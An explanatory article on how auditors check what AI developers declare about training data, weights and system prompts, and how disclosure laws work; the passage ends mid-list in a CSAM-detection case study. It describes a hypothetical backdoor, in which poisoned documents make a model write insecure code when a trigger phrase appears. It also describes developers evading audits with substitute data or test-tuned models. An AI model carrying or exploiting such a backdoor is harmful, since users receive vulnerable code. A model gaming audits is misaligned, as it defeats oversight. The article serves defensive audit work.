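# Auditing what a declared AI model or training dataset actually contains

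## What is declared about an AI model, and what would it mean to check it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of text instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Most people who rely on a chatbot or coding assistant have seen neither the weights of the model behind it nor the text used to train it.

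A developer may publish a summary of its training data, the name and version of the model it serves, or the standing instructions it gives that model. Some developers do this by choice, and others because a law on training data requires it. Each such statement is a declaration, and auditing it means having someone independent of the developer check whether it is true. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls this work verification and distinguishes it from open-ended assessment. An assessor tries to find out what data trained a model, whereas a verifier starts with a dataset, a model and the claim that the model was trained on that dataset, and tries to confirm or refute the claim.

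### What the developer declares

Tarnbrook, an invented company, sells access to a model called Heron. Maren Osei, an invented auditor, checks what Tarnbrook declares about Heron's training dataset, weights and system prompt.

The dataset holds two billion documents, about a trillion words of web pages, books and computer code. Training goes through the documents in batches and adjusts Heron's weights slightly after each batch. Once training ends, Heron runs without the dataset, and the documents affect it only through the weights. Tarnbrook then fine-tuned Heron by training it further on a much smaller dataset of example conversations, so that it would answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, count a developer's data as open only if it publishes the data from every stage of training. By that standard, a declaration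 that covers only the web pages is incomplete, because it omits the conversations Tarnbrook chose to shape how Heron responds.

The weights are 70 billion numbers in one large file. When a user types a question, Tarnbrook's servers turn the words into numbers and run them through a long series of multiplications with the weights to produce the next piece of the reply. The weights also have a provenance, meaning a documented origin and history. Companies often modify a model that someone else has published, so an auditor may first have to ask which model this is and what anyone has done to it since its release, questions listed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

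The system prompt is 900 words of plain English that Tarnbrook's software places at the start of every conversation. Heron processes it along with the user's message, and users usually don't see it. Tarnbrook can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the weights.

### Identity, contents and effect

Osei can ask three questions about any of these artefacts: whether it is the one Tarnbrook declared (identity), what it contains (contents), and what it makes Heron do (effect). People often confuse these questions.

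Osei can check whether she has the exact file Tarnbrook declared by using a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Tarnbrook can therefore publish the hash of Heron's weights in March and keep the weights themselves secret. When Osei receives a file in September, she computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, she has the file Tarnbrook committed to in March.

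In the version of a hash commitment described in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the developer adds a random number to the input before hashing it. Otherwise, a competitor could guess the wording of a short text such as a system prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched the developer's hash.

Now suppose that in January someone added five hundred documents to Tarnbrook's dataset, each pairing an odd phrase with computer code that contains a security hole. After training, Heron writes secure code unless a request contains the phrase, in which case it writes code with a security hole. Adding or altering training examples to give a model a behaviour its developer did not intend is called poisoning. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is the trigger. Tarnbrook, unaware of the change, publishes the hashes of the dataset and the weights in March, and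 in September Osei finds that both match. The matches establish that she has the dataset and model Tarnbrook declared, but the dataset still contains the five hundred documents and the weights still contain the backdoor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that when a developer records a model's hash on a blockchain, knowing exactly which model it is does not establish that anyone should trust it.

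Allen and colleagues point out that a model's training data does not fully determine its behavior, because the training procedure and the hardware it ran on also affect the result. An auditor who had read every document used to train Heron could therefore still be surprised by how it behaves.

The person behind the poisoning need not work at Tarnbrook. Zingg and colleagues distinguish an outsider who plants text on a forum in the hope that a developer will collect it, an employee who slips bad examples past the company's controls, and a company that poisons its own model, for instance so that an assistant secretly sends users' data back to the company. An attacker can also edit the finished weights directly and pass off the result as the original. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, calls this model poisoning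 and lists it, data poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate types. A hash helps detect model poisoning because the altered copy no longer matches the original's hash, but it can't detect poison that was already there when the developer computed the hash.

Even when checking identity, Osei has to be careful about what a match covers. Some developers declare a dataset as a list of web addresses. A hash of the list fixes the addresses, but the pages' owners can still change what is on them. A matching dataset also doesn't show that Heron was trained on it. Reuel and colleagues observe that a developer could show an auditor one dataset and train on another. Showing which dataset was used takes a proof of training. For this, *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a committed record of every training step, which a checker occasionally challenges.

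An auditor could easily answer the other two questions about many declared things, such as a contract or a short program, by reading them. Osei can read the system prompt in about four minutes. Reading the dataset's trillion words nonstop at 250 words a minute would take her some 7,600 years. Reading the 70 billion weights at one a second would take about 2,200 years, and she would learn nothing from them, because no single number means anything by itself. Zingg and colleagues contrast this with open-source software, where programmers write code for other people to read and anyone can rebuild the program from the published code and compare the result bit by bit. They judge the training data of the leading models too large for either people or automated tools to inspect in the depth needed to find vulnerabilities. They also find no clear link from weights to behaviour that a reader could follow.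 The difficulty in auditing a model's declarations is that Osei can prove she has the right dataset and weights and still be unable to say what is in them.

### Hash trees, signatures and attestation

Tarnbrook may refuse to hand over the whole dataset, for reasons of privacy, copyright or trade secrecy. It can still prove that a particular document belongs to the dataset it committed to, using a hash tree (cryptographers call it a Merkle tree). Take eight documents:

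1. Tarnbrook hashes each document, which gives eight strings.
2. It joins neighbouring strings in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four, then does the same again for two, and again for one. It publishes that last string, the root.
3. To show that document 3 belongs, Tarnbrook gives Osei document 3 and three strings: the hash of document 4, the combined hash of documents 1 and 2, and the combined hash of documents 5 to 8.
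4. Osei hashes document 3, combines it with the other strings in order, and checks that she arrives at the published root.

She has seen only one document. Each doubling of the dataset adds one string to the proof, so for Tarnbrook's two billion documents she needs 31 strings, about a kilobyte. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes each example's source and licence in the bottom-level hashes, so a developer cannot change them later without detection. An ordinary hash tree is much less useful for proving absence. A novelist who wants to know that her book is *not* in the dataset learns nothing from a proof that some other document is.

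Anyone can compute a hash, and a hash on a web page does not show who put it there. A digital signature identifies who signed the hash. Tarnbrook holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It signs a hash with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that only the holder of the secret key could have made the signature. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies signatures to a list of claims about a model's data versions, training scripts and settings, and ties the list to the hash of the model file so that nobody can attach it to a different model. Osei then knows who made the claims and which file they concern, but not whether the claims are true. If one is false, the signature may be useful to her in court as evidence that Tarnbrook made it.

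Even if Osei holds the right file, Tarnbrook's servers may run a different model for customers. Hardware attestation addresses this with processors that can run a program in an isolated area, where even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a procedure in which the processor hashes the code and settings it loads, and Osei sends it a fresh random number. The processor then returns a report containing the hash and her number, signed with a key built into the chip that the manufacturer vouches for. Her number shows that the report was not reused from an earlier check. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out a design in which the report also covers hashes of the model's weights and the audit's test code, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

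Attestation slows a model down little enough to be practical. Allen and colleagues report a slowdown below 7 per cent for one model of 8 billion weights running on such hardware, and close to none for one of 70 billion. They warn that the chips guard against hostile software but may not keep out someone with physical access to the machine, so the data centre has to be trustworthy as well. The design also would not stop a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue false reports. And the chips have bugs, such as ÆPIC Leak, which let attackers forge attestations with software alone. With attestation, Osei has to trust a chip maker and a data centre instead of Tarnbrook, which is often an improvement, since neither has much reason to lie about Heron.

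### What the auditor is allowed to see

How far Osei gets depends on what Tarnbrook lets her touch.

| Access | What Osei has | What she can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Declarations, policies, answers to her questions | Whether Tarnbrook's statements agree with one another and with the law |
| Black-box | She sends Heron inputs and reads its outputs | Effect, on the inputs she thinks of trying |
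| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity; she can also fine-tune it | Identity of the weights; effect, with stronger tests |
| Training data | The documents themselves | Contents of the dataset |
| Training transcript | Data, data order, settings and saved intermediate weights | Whether this data, processed this way, leads to these weights |

Writers on auditing define the levels of access differently, and the levels do not always build on one another. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put training data, code and documentation in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, so under their scheme an auditor who has all the weights still cannot evaluate the dataset. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data under white-box access. It also describes a grey-box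 level, between white-box and black-box, for someone who has the logs and the system prompt in use but not the weights, typically a business that runs its own service on another company's model. An audit report that mentions only "white-box access" may therefore leave it unclear whether anyone looked at the data.

Writers also disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues answer that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The backdoor in Heron is an example of the first problem, because Osei could send the model ten thousand coding requests and find nothing wrong if none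 of them contained the backdoor's trigger phrase.

### False positives, misses and lies

When Osei compares hashes, she gets a yes or a no that is, for practical purposes, always right. Most checks of contents and effect are more like medical tests, which can flag a clean case (a false positive) or pass a bad one (a miss). Loosening the test to reduce misses usually produces more false positives, and in a training dataset there can be too many to review. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only one clean document in a thousand. On Tarnbrook's dataset, it would flag 450 of the five hundred bad documents along with two million good ones. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person about 17 working years.

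Cryptography can sometimes eliminate both false acceptances and false rejections. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) reports a method that does this when proving overall properties of a training dataset, such as its mix of categories. Checking the property took few computing resources, but running the model's training under the same cryptographic protection took so many that the method is hard to use across many developers.

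These checks get harder if Tarnbrook may be lying. Random sampling can find honest mistakes because nobody has tried to hide them. If Tarnbrook has carelessly mislabelled the licence on one document in a hundred, a random sample of 500 has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the mislabelled documents. Someone who wants to hide something can keep it rare enough that sampling will probably miss it. A random sample of 10,000 documents has about one chance in 400 of including any of the five hundred poisoned ones. A dishonest developer can also choose what the auditor samples from, by handing over a clean dataset that was never used to train Heron or by answering the auditor's queries from a different model.

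*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit that differ in how far auditors trust the company. At the lowest level, which the group estimates very roughly would cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors spend a few weeks testing mostly through black-box access and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find glaring gaps between policy and documentation, but will not find deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors spend months with internal records and staff interviews. They can catch negligence or cherry-picked results, but still assume that the samples they see are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels, with white-box access and monitoring over years, are meant to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026 the group judged the third level very difficult at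 best and the fourth infeasible.

Zingg and colleagues note that an auditor who finds a backdoor will struggle to prove that the developer is responsible, because an outsider could have poisoned the data before the developer collected it. This applies to Tarnbrook, which gathers much of its text from the open web, where anyone can plant a document.

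## What must developers say about their training data, and can it be checked from the documents?

Documents are the easiest evidence for Osei to get. In a few days, she can read everything Tarnbrook has written about Heron's training data and compare the documents with one another and with outside records, without opening the dataset.

### The documents an auditor starts from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed describing a dataset in a datasheet, like the sheet that lists an electronic component's properties. The people who built the dataset answer several dozen questions about why they built it, what each item is, how they collected and cleaned the items, what the dataset is suitable for and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, since the questions were partly meant to make the builders think about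 what they were doing.

A model card is the developer's description of a finished model, covering its version, intended uses and performance, including its performance for different groups of people. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, who proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), asked for little about training data because they expected that some developers could not disclose it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey that found cards for only 44.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

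A provenance record describes what happened to the data between collection and training. In PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, an entry can link a thing (a file of forum posts) to an activity (removing duplicates) and to the person or program responsible. Tarnbrook's software can write these entries as it processes the data, so Osei could follow the forum posts from download to training file.

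A bill of materials is an inventory of components in a format that software can read. Programmers use it to track which libraries a product contains, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An SPDX entry for a dataset can hold its size, its licence, how its makers collected and processed it, its known biases and whether it includes sensitive personal information. It can also link the dataset to the model it trained. Tools can fill in names, versions and hashes, but people have to write most of the rest. Osei can have a program compare the dataset's hash in the bill with the one Tarnbrook published in March, but the program can't check whether an entry such as "known biases: none" is true.

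Tarnbrook, or software it runs, supplies the entries in all of these documents, and nobody outside the company has to review them first.

### The EU's training data summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for this summary, which covers every stage of training, so Tarnbrook must account for its example conversations as well as its web pages. The summary does not cover text that a model receives only while running, such as Heron's system prompt.

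How much Tarnbrook must publish depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What Tarnbrook must publish | What it may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3 per cent of the public data of its kind) | Names of smaller ones, which it describes in general terms |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it and what it contains |
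| Private datasets from other sellers | Names, if already publicly known | Names that are not public |
| Web pages it collected itself | Name and behaviour of each crawler (the program that downloads pages), dates, types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The data itself |
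| Text written by AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | Names of unreleased models, which it describes in general terms |

If Tarnbrook collected pages from ten million domains, it would have to list a million of them. A small or medium-sized company would not have to list more than 1,000. A novelist whose website is not on the list can ask Tarnbrook whether it used her pages. The Commission recommends that Tarnbrook answer but does not require it to.

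The summary is even vaguer about the size of the data. Developers measure text in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and four tokens make roughly three English words. Heron's trillion words come to about 1.3 trillion tokens, so Tarnbrook ticks the box for 1 billion to 10 trillion. It would tick the same box for a dataset a thousandth of the size. Tarnbrook also does not have to disclose its mix of sources, because the Commission treats the exact mix as commercially sensitive. Osei therefore cannot tell from the summary whether a named dataset supplied half of Heron's training data or a fiftieth.

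Summaries can also leave out training data when one company builds on another's model. A company that modifies Heron enough to become its provider under the Act reports only the data it added and refers to Tarnbrook's summary for the rest. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 need no summary until August 2027, so the original model may not have one yet. Blankvoort and colleagues found this gap in the summary for SmolLM3, which Hugging Face developed from an earlier model whose training data the summary does not describe.

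The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the Office at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Office may check whether Tarnbrook filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a particular book was in the data, because the Commission rules out a "work-by-work assessment".

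### What developers have published

Large developers mostly ignored the duty in its first year, when nobody could enforce it. OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found four summaries, all from smaller or open developers, and an unlabelled file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

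They assessed all five documents in a peer-reviewed study. They broke the Commission's template into 242 questions, each testing one of six qualities: clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension. An evaluator scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance, and a second evaluator verified the scores. The first four qualities make up a transparency score. The last two make up a usefulness score, which roughly measures whether an affected person could find the information and act on it.

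Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, came first with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 failed with 33 and 25. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information, and it left out the questions on users' data. Blankvoort and colleagues argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small teams could write a good summary, well-funded laboratories could too.

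A high score is limited evidence of what the training data contains, because the evaluators graded only the documents. Bria AI, an image-model company that declares it trained only on licensed data, scored 87 and 95 per cent. The template has so few questions about licensed data that Bria could earn full marks on that part by answering a couple of them.

The AI Office began sending formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the start date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. More than thirty requests went to companies that had published no summary and had not joined informal talks with the Office. In October the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that closer to twenty companies had been asked about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska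 chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

Publication has certainly picked up. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December the count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* was 80, with another 46 models that the lab believes should have one. These are its entries for some leading developers:

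| Developer | Examples with a summary | Examples without one | Grades (transparency / usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sora 2 | C+ / D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | C to C+ / D+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Veo 3.1 | C+ / C |
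| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image | None listed | C / D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | None listed | C / C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4 | Devstral 2 | C / C |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | None listed | D+ / D+ |

Neither of the lab's lists includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. The models with an A for transparency all come from European developers that are not in the table.

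The low grades mostly reflect missing details. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and each version holds different pages. Some answers were noncommittal. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

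The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers run, covers more than the EU summary. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the bar for several indicators that year and scored some companies for the first time, so the drop doesn't mean that every company became more secretive.

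### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that the public in California can use must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories in it, including how the developer acquired the data, whether it contains copyrighted or private material, how the developer cleaned it and whether any of it is synthetic. The Act creates no inspector comparable to the AI Office. Developers need not list individual works, so an illustrator who suspects that a company used her drawings may get no more than the name of a source and a range of dates to look into, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

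xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the state enforcing the law. It argues that the law compels speech, which would violate the First Amendment, and takes trade secrets without compensation, which would violate the Fifth. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). That ruling left open whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* points out. xAI appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of its case, Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

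### Licences checked against their sources

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). For each dataset, the group compared the licence given in the creators' own paper, web page or code repository with the licence shown on the popular sites that host or list datasets.

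The sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and where they did show one, it was wrong more than half the time. The group cut the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30 per cent by tracing the sources. The correct licence was often stricter than the one on the site. A developer who copies licence information from such a site can therefore publish a false declaration in good faith, and an auditor who checks the declaration against the same site will not detect the error.

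Later work by the group found the same problem in the sources from which datasets are built. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80 per cent of the material in widely used ones came from sources that forbid commercial use. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains and their robots.txt files, in which site owners state which crawlers may collect their pages. Within a year, new restrictions closed off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Whether a developer respected a site owner's wishes can therefore depend on the month it collected the page, so failing to document the Common Crawl version is more serious than it sounds.

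### The choices a summary leaves out

In Orr's view, even a perfectly filled-in summary would miss what matters most, which is why the data was included. Those reasons determine whose data a company takes and whose interests it protects. For example, developers don't publish the rules that decide which pages a crawler fetches first, and these rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that people build datasets by trial and error but document them afterwards as an orderly sequence of steps, so readers can't see which decisions might have gone the other way.

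The Commission's template supports his point. Developers must describe how they removed illegal content, but the instructions expressly exclude the choices they made to improve the model's abilities. If Tarnbrook had removed every page from small forums because a scoring program rated them poorly, its EU summary would not have to mention this.

Defenders of disclosure laws reply that plain facts are useful because other people can test them. The Center for Investigative Reporting made this argument in a brief supporting California, and IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity': Elon Musk Loses Crucial Round in Court Battle* describes the example it gave. After the courts struck down a disclosure rule for pregnancy centres in 2018, one of the Center's reporters spent more than a year tracing contracts and tax filings to learn how Florida clinics operated. A disclosure form might have given her much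 of that information. Blankvoort and colleagues make a similar case for copyright holders, who can't tell whether a company respected their wishes without knowing what it collected.

Suppose Tarnbrook declares that its crawler is called TarnBot and that it stopped collecting in June. If a newspaper finds TarnBot in its server logs for September, it has evidence against the declaration without needing to know why Tarnbrook wanted its articles. This check works only if Tarnbrook has published a crawler name and a date. The defenders' reply is therefore sound for a summary like the one for Apertus, but weak for the many summaries that omit these details. Orr's objection applies to both kinds of summary, though stricter enforcement of the existing template would at least give outsiders something to test.

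### What a document check can catch

Osei first looks for gaps, such as an empty list of domains, which she can spot without any technical knowledge. She then looks for contradictions, such as a summary that gives June 2025 as the last collection date and a bill of materials that lists a Common Crawl snapshot from September. She also traces a sample of licences to the original publishers, as the Data Provenance Initiative did. Tarnbrook has to explain each discrepancy, though none of them proves bad faith. In the EU, it can be fined for giving the AI Office a misleading explanation.

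Osei will not catch a false statement that Tarnbrook repeats consistently. If Tarnbrook trained Heron on pirated books and left them out of the datasheet, the bill of materials and the EU summary, the three documents would agree, and Osei would have no evidence against them unless a lawsuit or a whistleblower revealed the omission. She would need technical proof of which data went into training.

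Tarnbrook doesn't know about the five hundred poisoned documents, so it can correctly state the website they came from, the licence, the dates and the size without revealing the poisoning. To find the poisoned documents, Osei has to search the data itself.

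## How do auditors find out what is inside a dataset they have been given?

Suppose Tarnbrook gives way and lets Osei copy Heron's whole training dataset onto her own computer. The copy's hash matches the one Tarnbrook published in March, so she has the right two billion documents. She can read a few herself and run programs over the rest, but each program finds only the kind of thing its maker designed it to find.

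### Random samples

Osei uses her own random number generator to pick which documents to read, so that Tarnbrook can't steer her towards clean ones. A random sample will reveal common problems, such as careless licence errors.

Failing to find something in a sample is weaker evidence than finding it. If an auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 documents and finds no medical records, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one document in a thousand contains one. In a dataset of two billion documents, almost two million could still contain medical records.

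An auditor can improve on a random sample of the whole dataset by sampling each source separately. A forum that supplies one document in ten thousand would probably not appear in a random sample of 3,000, but reading 200 documents from that forum would give her a fair idea of what it contains. She would need some reason, though, to pick that forum out of millions of websites.

### Counting duplicates and personal data

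A program can go through every document in a dataset if its task is simple enough. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses, mostly forms of counting, on ten datasets used to train text and image models. To count duplicates, they hashed the text of each document and looked for hashes that occurred more than once. About half the documents in RedPajama, a public collection of 930 million, were duplicates. In OSCAR, a web dataset, one message telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times.

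Hashing misses near-duplicates. The makers of C4 had already removed its exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found clusters of near-copies by counting how many documents had each length. The counts should change smoothly from one length to the next, so they looked at sudden spikes and found pages that software had generated from a template, such as phone directory pages that differed only in the number.

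"What's In My Big Data?" reports a search for personal data that looked for strings shaped like an email address, phone number or internet address, with 100 random matches checked by hand in each dataset. The largest dataset, mC4-en, contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. Of the matches checked there, 92 per cent of the email addresses were real, against 66 per cent of the phone numbers. In a dataset of image captions, only 7 per cent of the supposed phone numbers were real. This kind of check measures only false positives, so it can't reveal addresses that the search missed, for instance because someone had written "at" instead of "@".

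### Exact and fuzzy search

Scanning a trillion words for every query would be slow, so search tools build an index first. One common kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the computer checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry in the list, then repeats this with the half where the phrase would be. This takes about forty steps for a trillion positions.

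In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed such an index to less than half the size of the text and built one for 46 terabytes of web pages and other documents. They used it to look for leaked benchmarks, standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models. A model that saw the questions during training may answer them from memory. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the item as leaked if at least 80 per cent of the pieces appeared in a dataset.

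| Benchmark | Subject | Leaked into The Pile (text up to 2020) | Leaked into DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Leaked into Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General and professional knowledge | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

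A language model then sorted the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 83 per cent of the leaked items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 1 per cent were accidental matches. Osei can use the same method to check Tarnbrook's model card. If the card reports a high MMLU score and a quarter of MMLU is in the dataset, the score may overstate what Heron can do.

Exact search misses a test question if its wording, or even its capitalization, has changed. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzy search that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, so a search for "gold medal" can also return "bronze medals". The number of possible variants grows rapidly with the length of the phrase, so the program builds them word by word and drops any beginning that does not occur in the dataset. It nearly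 always answered within 0.3 seconds on a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, and it found leaked test questions that exact search had missed.

An auditor can also search the training data for passages that a model writes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool takes a reply, finds the longest passages that appear word for word among 3.2 billion training documents, and shows those documents in about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the reply. The tool also works less well when text has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke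 the match into short fragments that many documents share.

If Osei knew the trigger phrase of Heron's backdoor, an exact search would find all five hundred poisoned documents within seconds. She can't run that search unless tests of the model reveal the phrase.

### Classifiers and language models as readers

Some checks, such as finding toxic language, require judgement about meaning. Auditors can use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort documents into categories, or search for terms on a list. Elazar and colleagues flagged between 1 and 16.5 per cent of documents as toxic with a classifier, depending on the dataset, and between 0.01 and 16.6 per cent with a list of toxic terms. A classifier tends to miss text that differs from the examples it learned from, while a word list misses any insult that isn't on it.

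A language model can read a document and rate it against written instructions, so an auditor can look for a new problem without first collecting thousands of examples. *Safactory* (2026) describes an audit tool for fine-tuning datasets with 23 checkers covering 13 risks, including leaked secrets, personal data and backdoors. Some checkers are trained classifiers, and others use a language model to check, for example, whether an answer contradicts itself or flatters the user. The tool reports findings for each document and combines them into a safety score, with weights that the auditor sets.

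Cost no longer rules out reading everything this way. At ten cents per million tokens, a small model could read Heron's 1.3 trillion tokens for about $130,000. False positives are the bigger obstacle, as with the scanner that wrongly flagged two million clean documents. A model that reads documents one at a time may also miss Heron's poison, because many honest programmers publish code with security holes. The suspicious pattern is the same odd phrase appearing with bad code five hundred times, which can't be seen in any single document.

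### Lists of known files and the case of LAION-5B

Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints, or hashes, of abuse images they have identified, and an auditor can check a dataset against these lists. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies of a file, while perceptual hashes, such as those of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match copies that have been resized or saved in another format. An auditor can't use either kind to find an image that nobody has reported.

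LAION-5B lists more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, a non-profit organisation, compiled it automatically from Common Crawl, and the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from part of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre. Most US institutions may not legally view such images, so he needed a method that did not involve looking at them. He described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

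1. Thiel picked the entries most likely to be abuse images, mainly by using the "not safe for work" ratings that LAION's own software had given them. He sent the links to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and compared their fingerprints with its list.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such images, and they weeded out mistakes.
3. He used LAION's numerical descriptions of the images to find the ones most similar to the confirmed matches, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
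4. He ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find images that were on no list, and the Canadian Centre checked its top results.
5. He compared the exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

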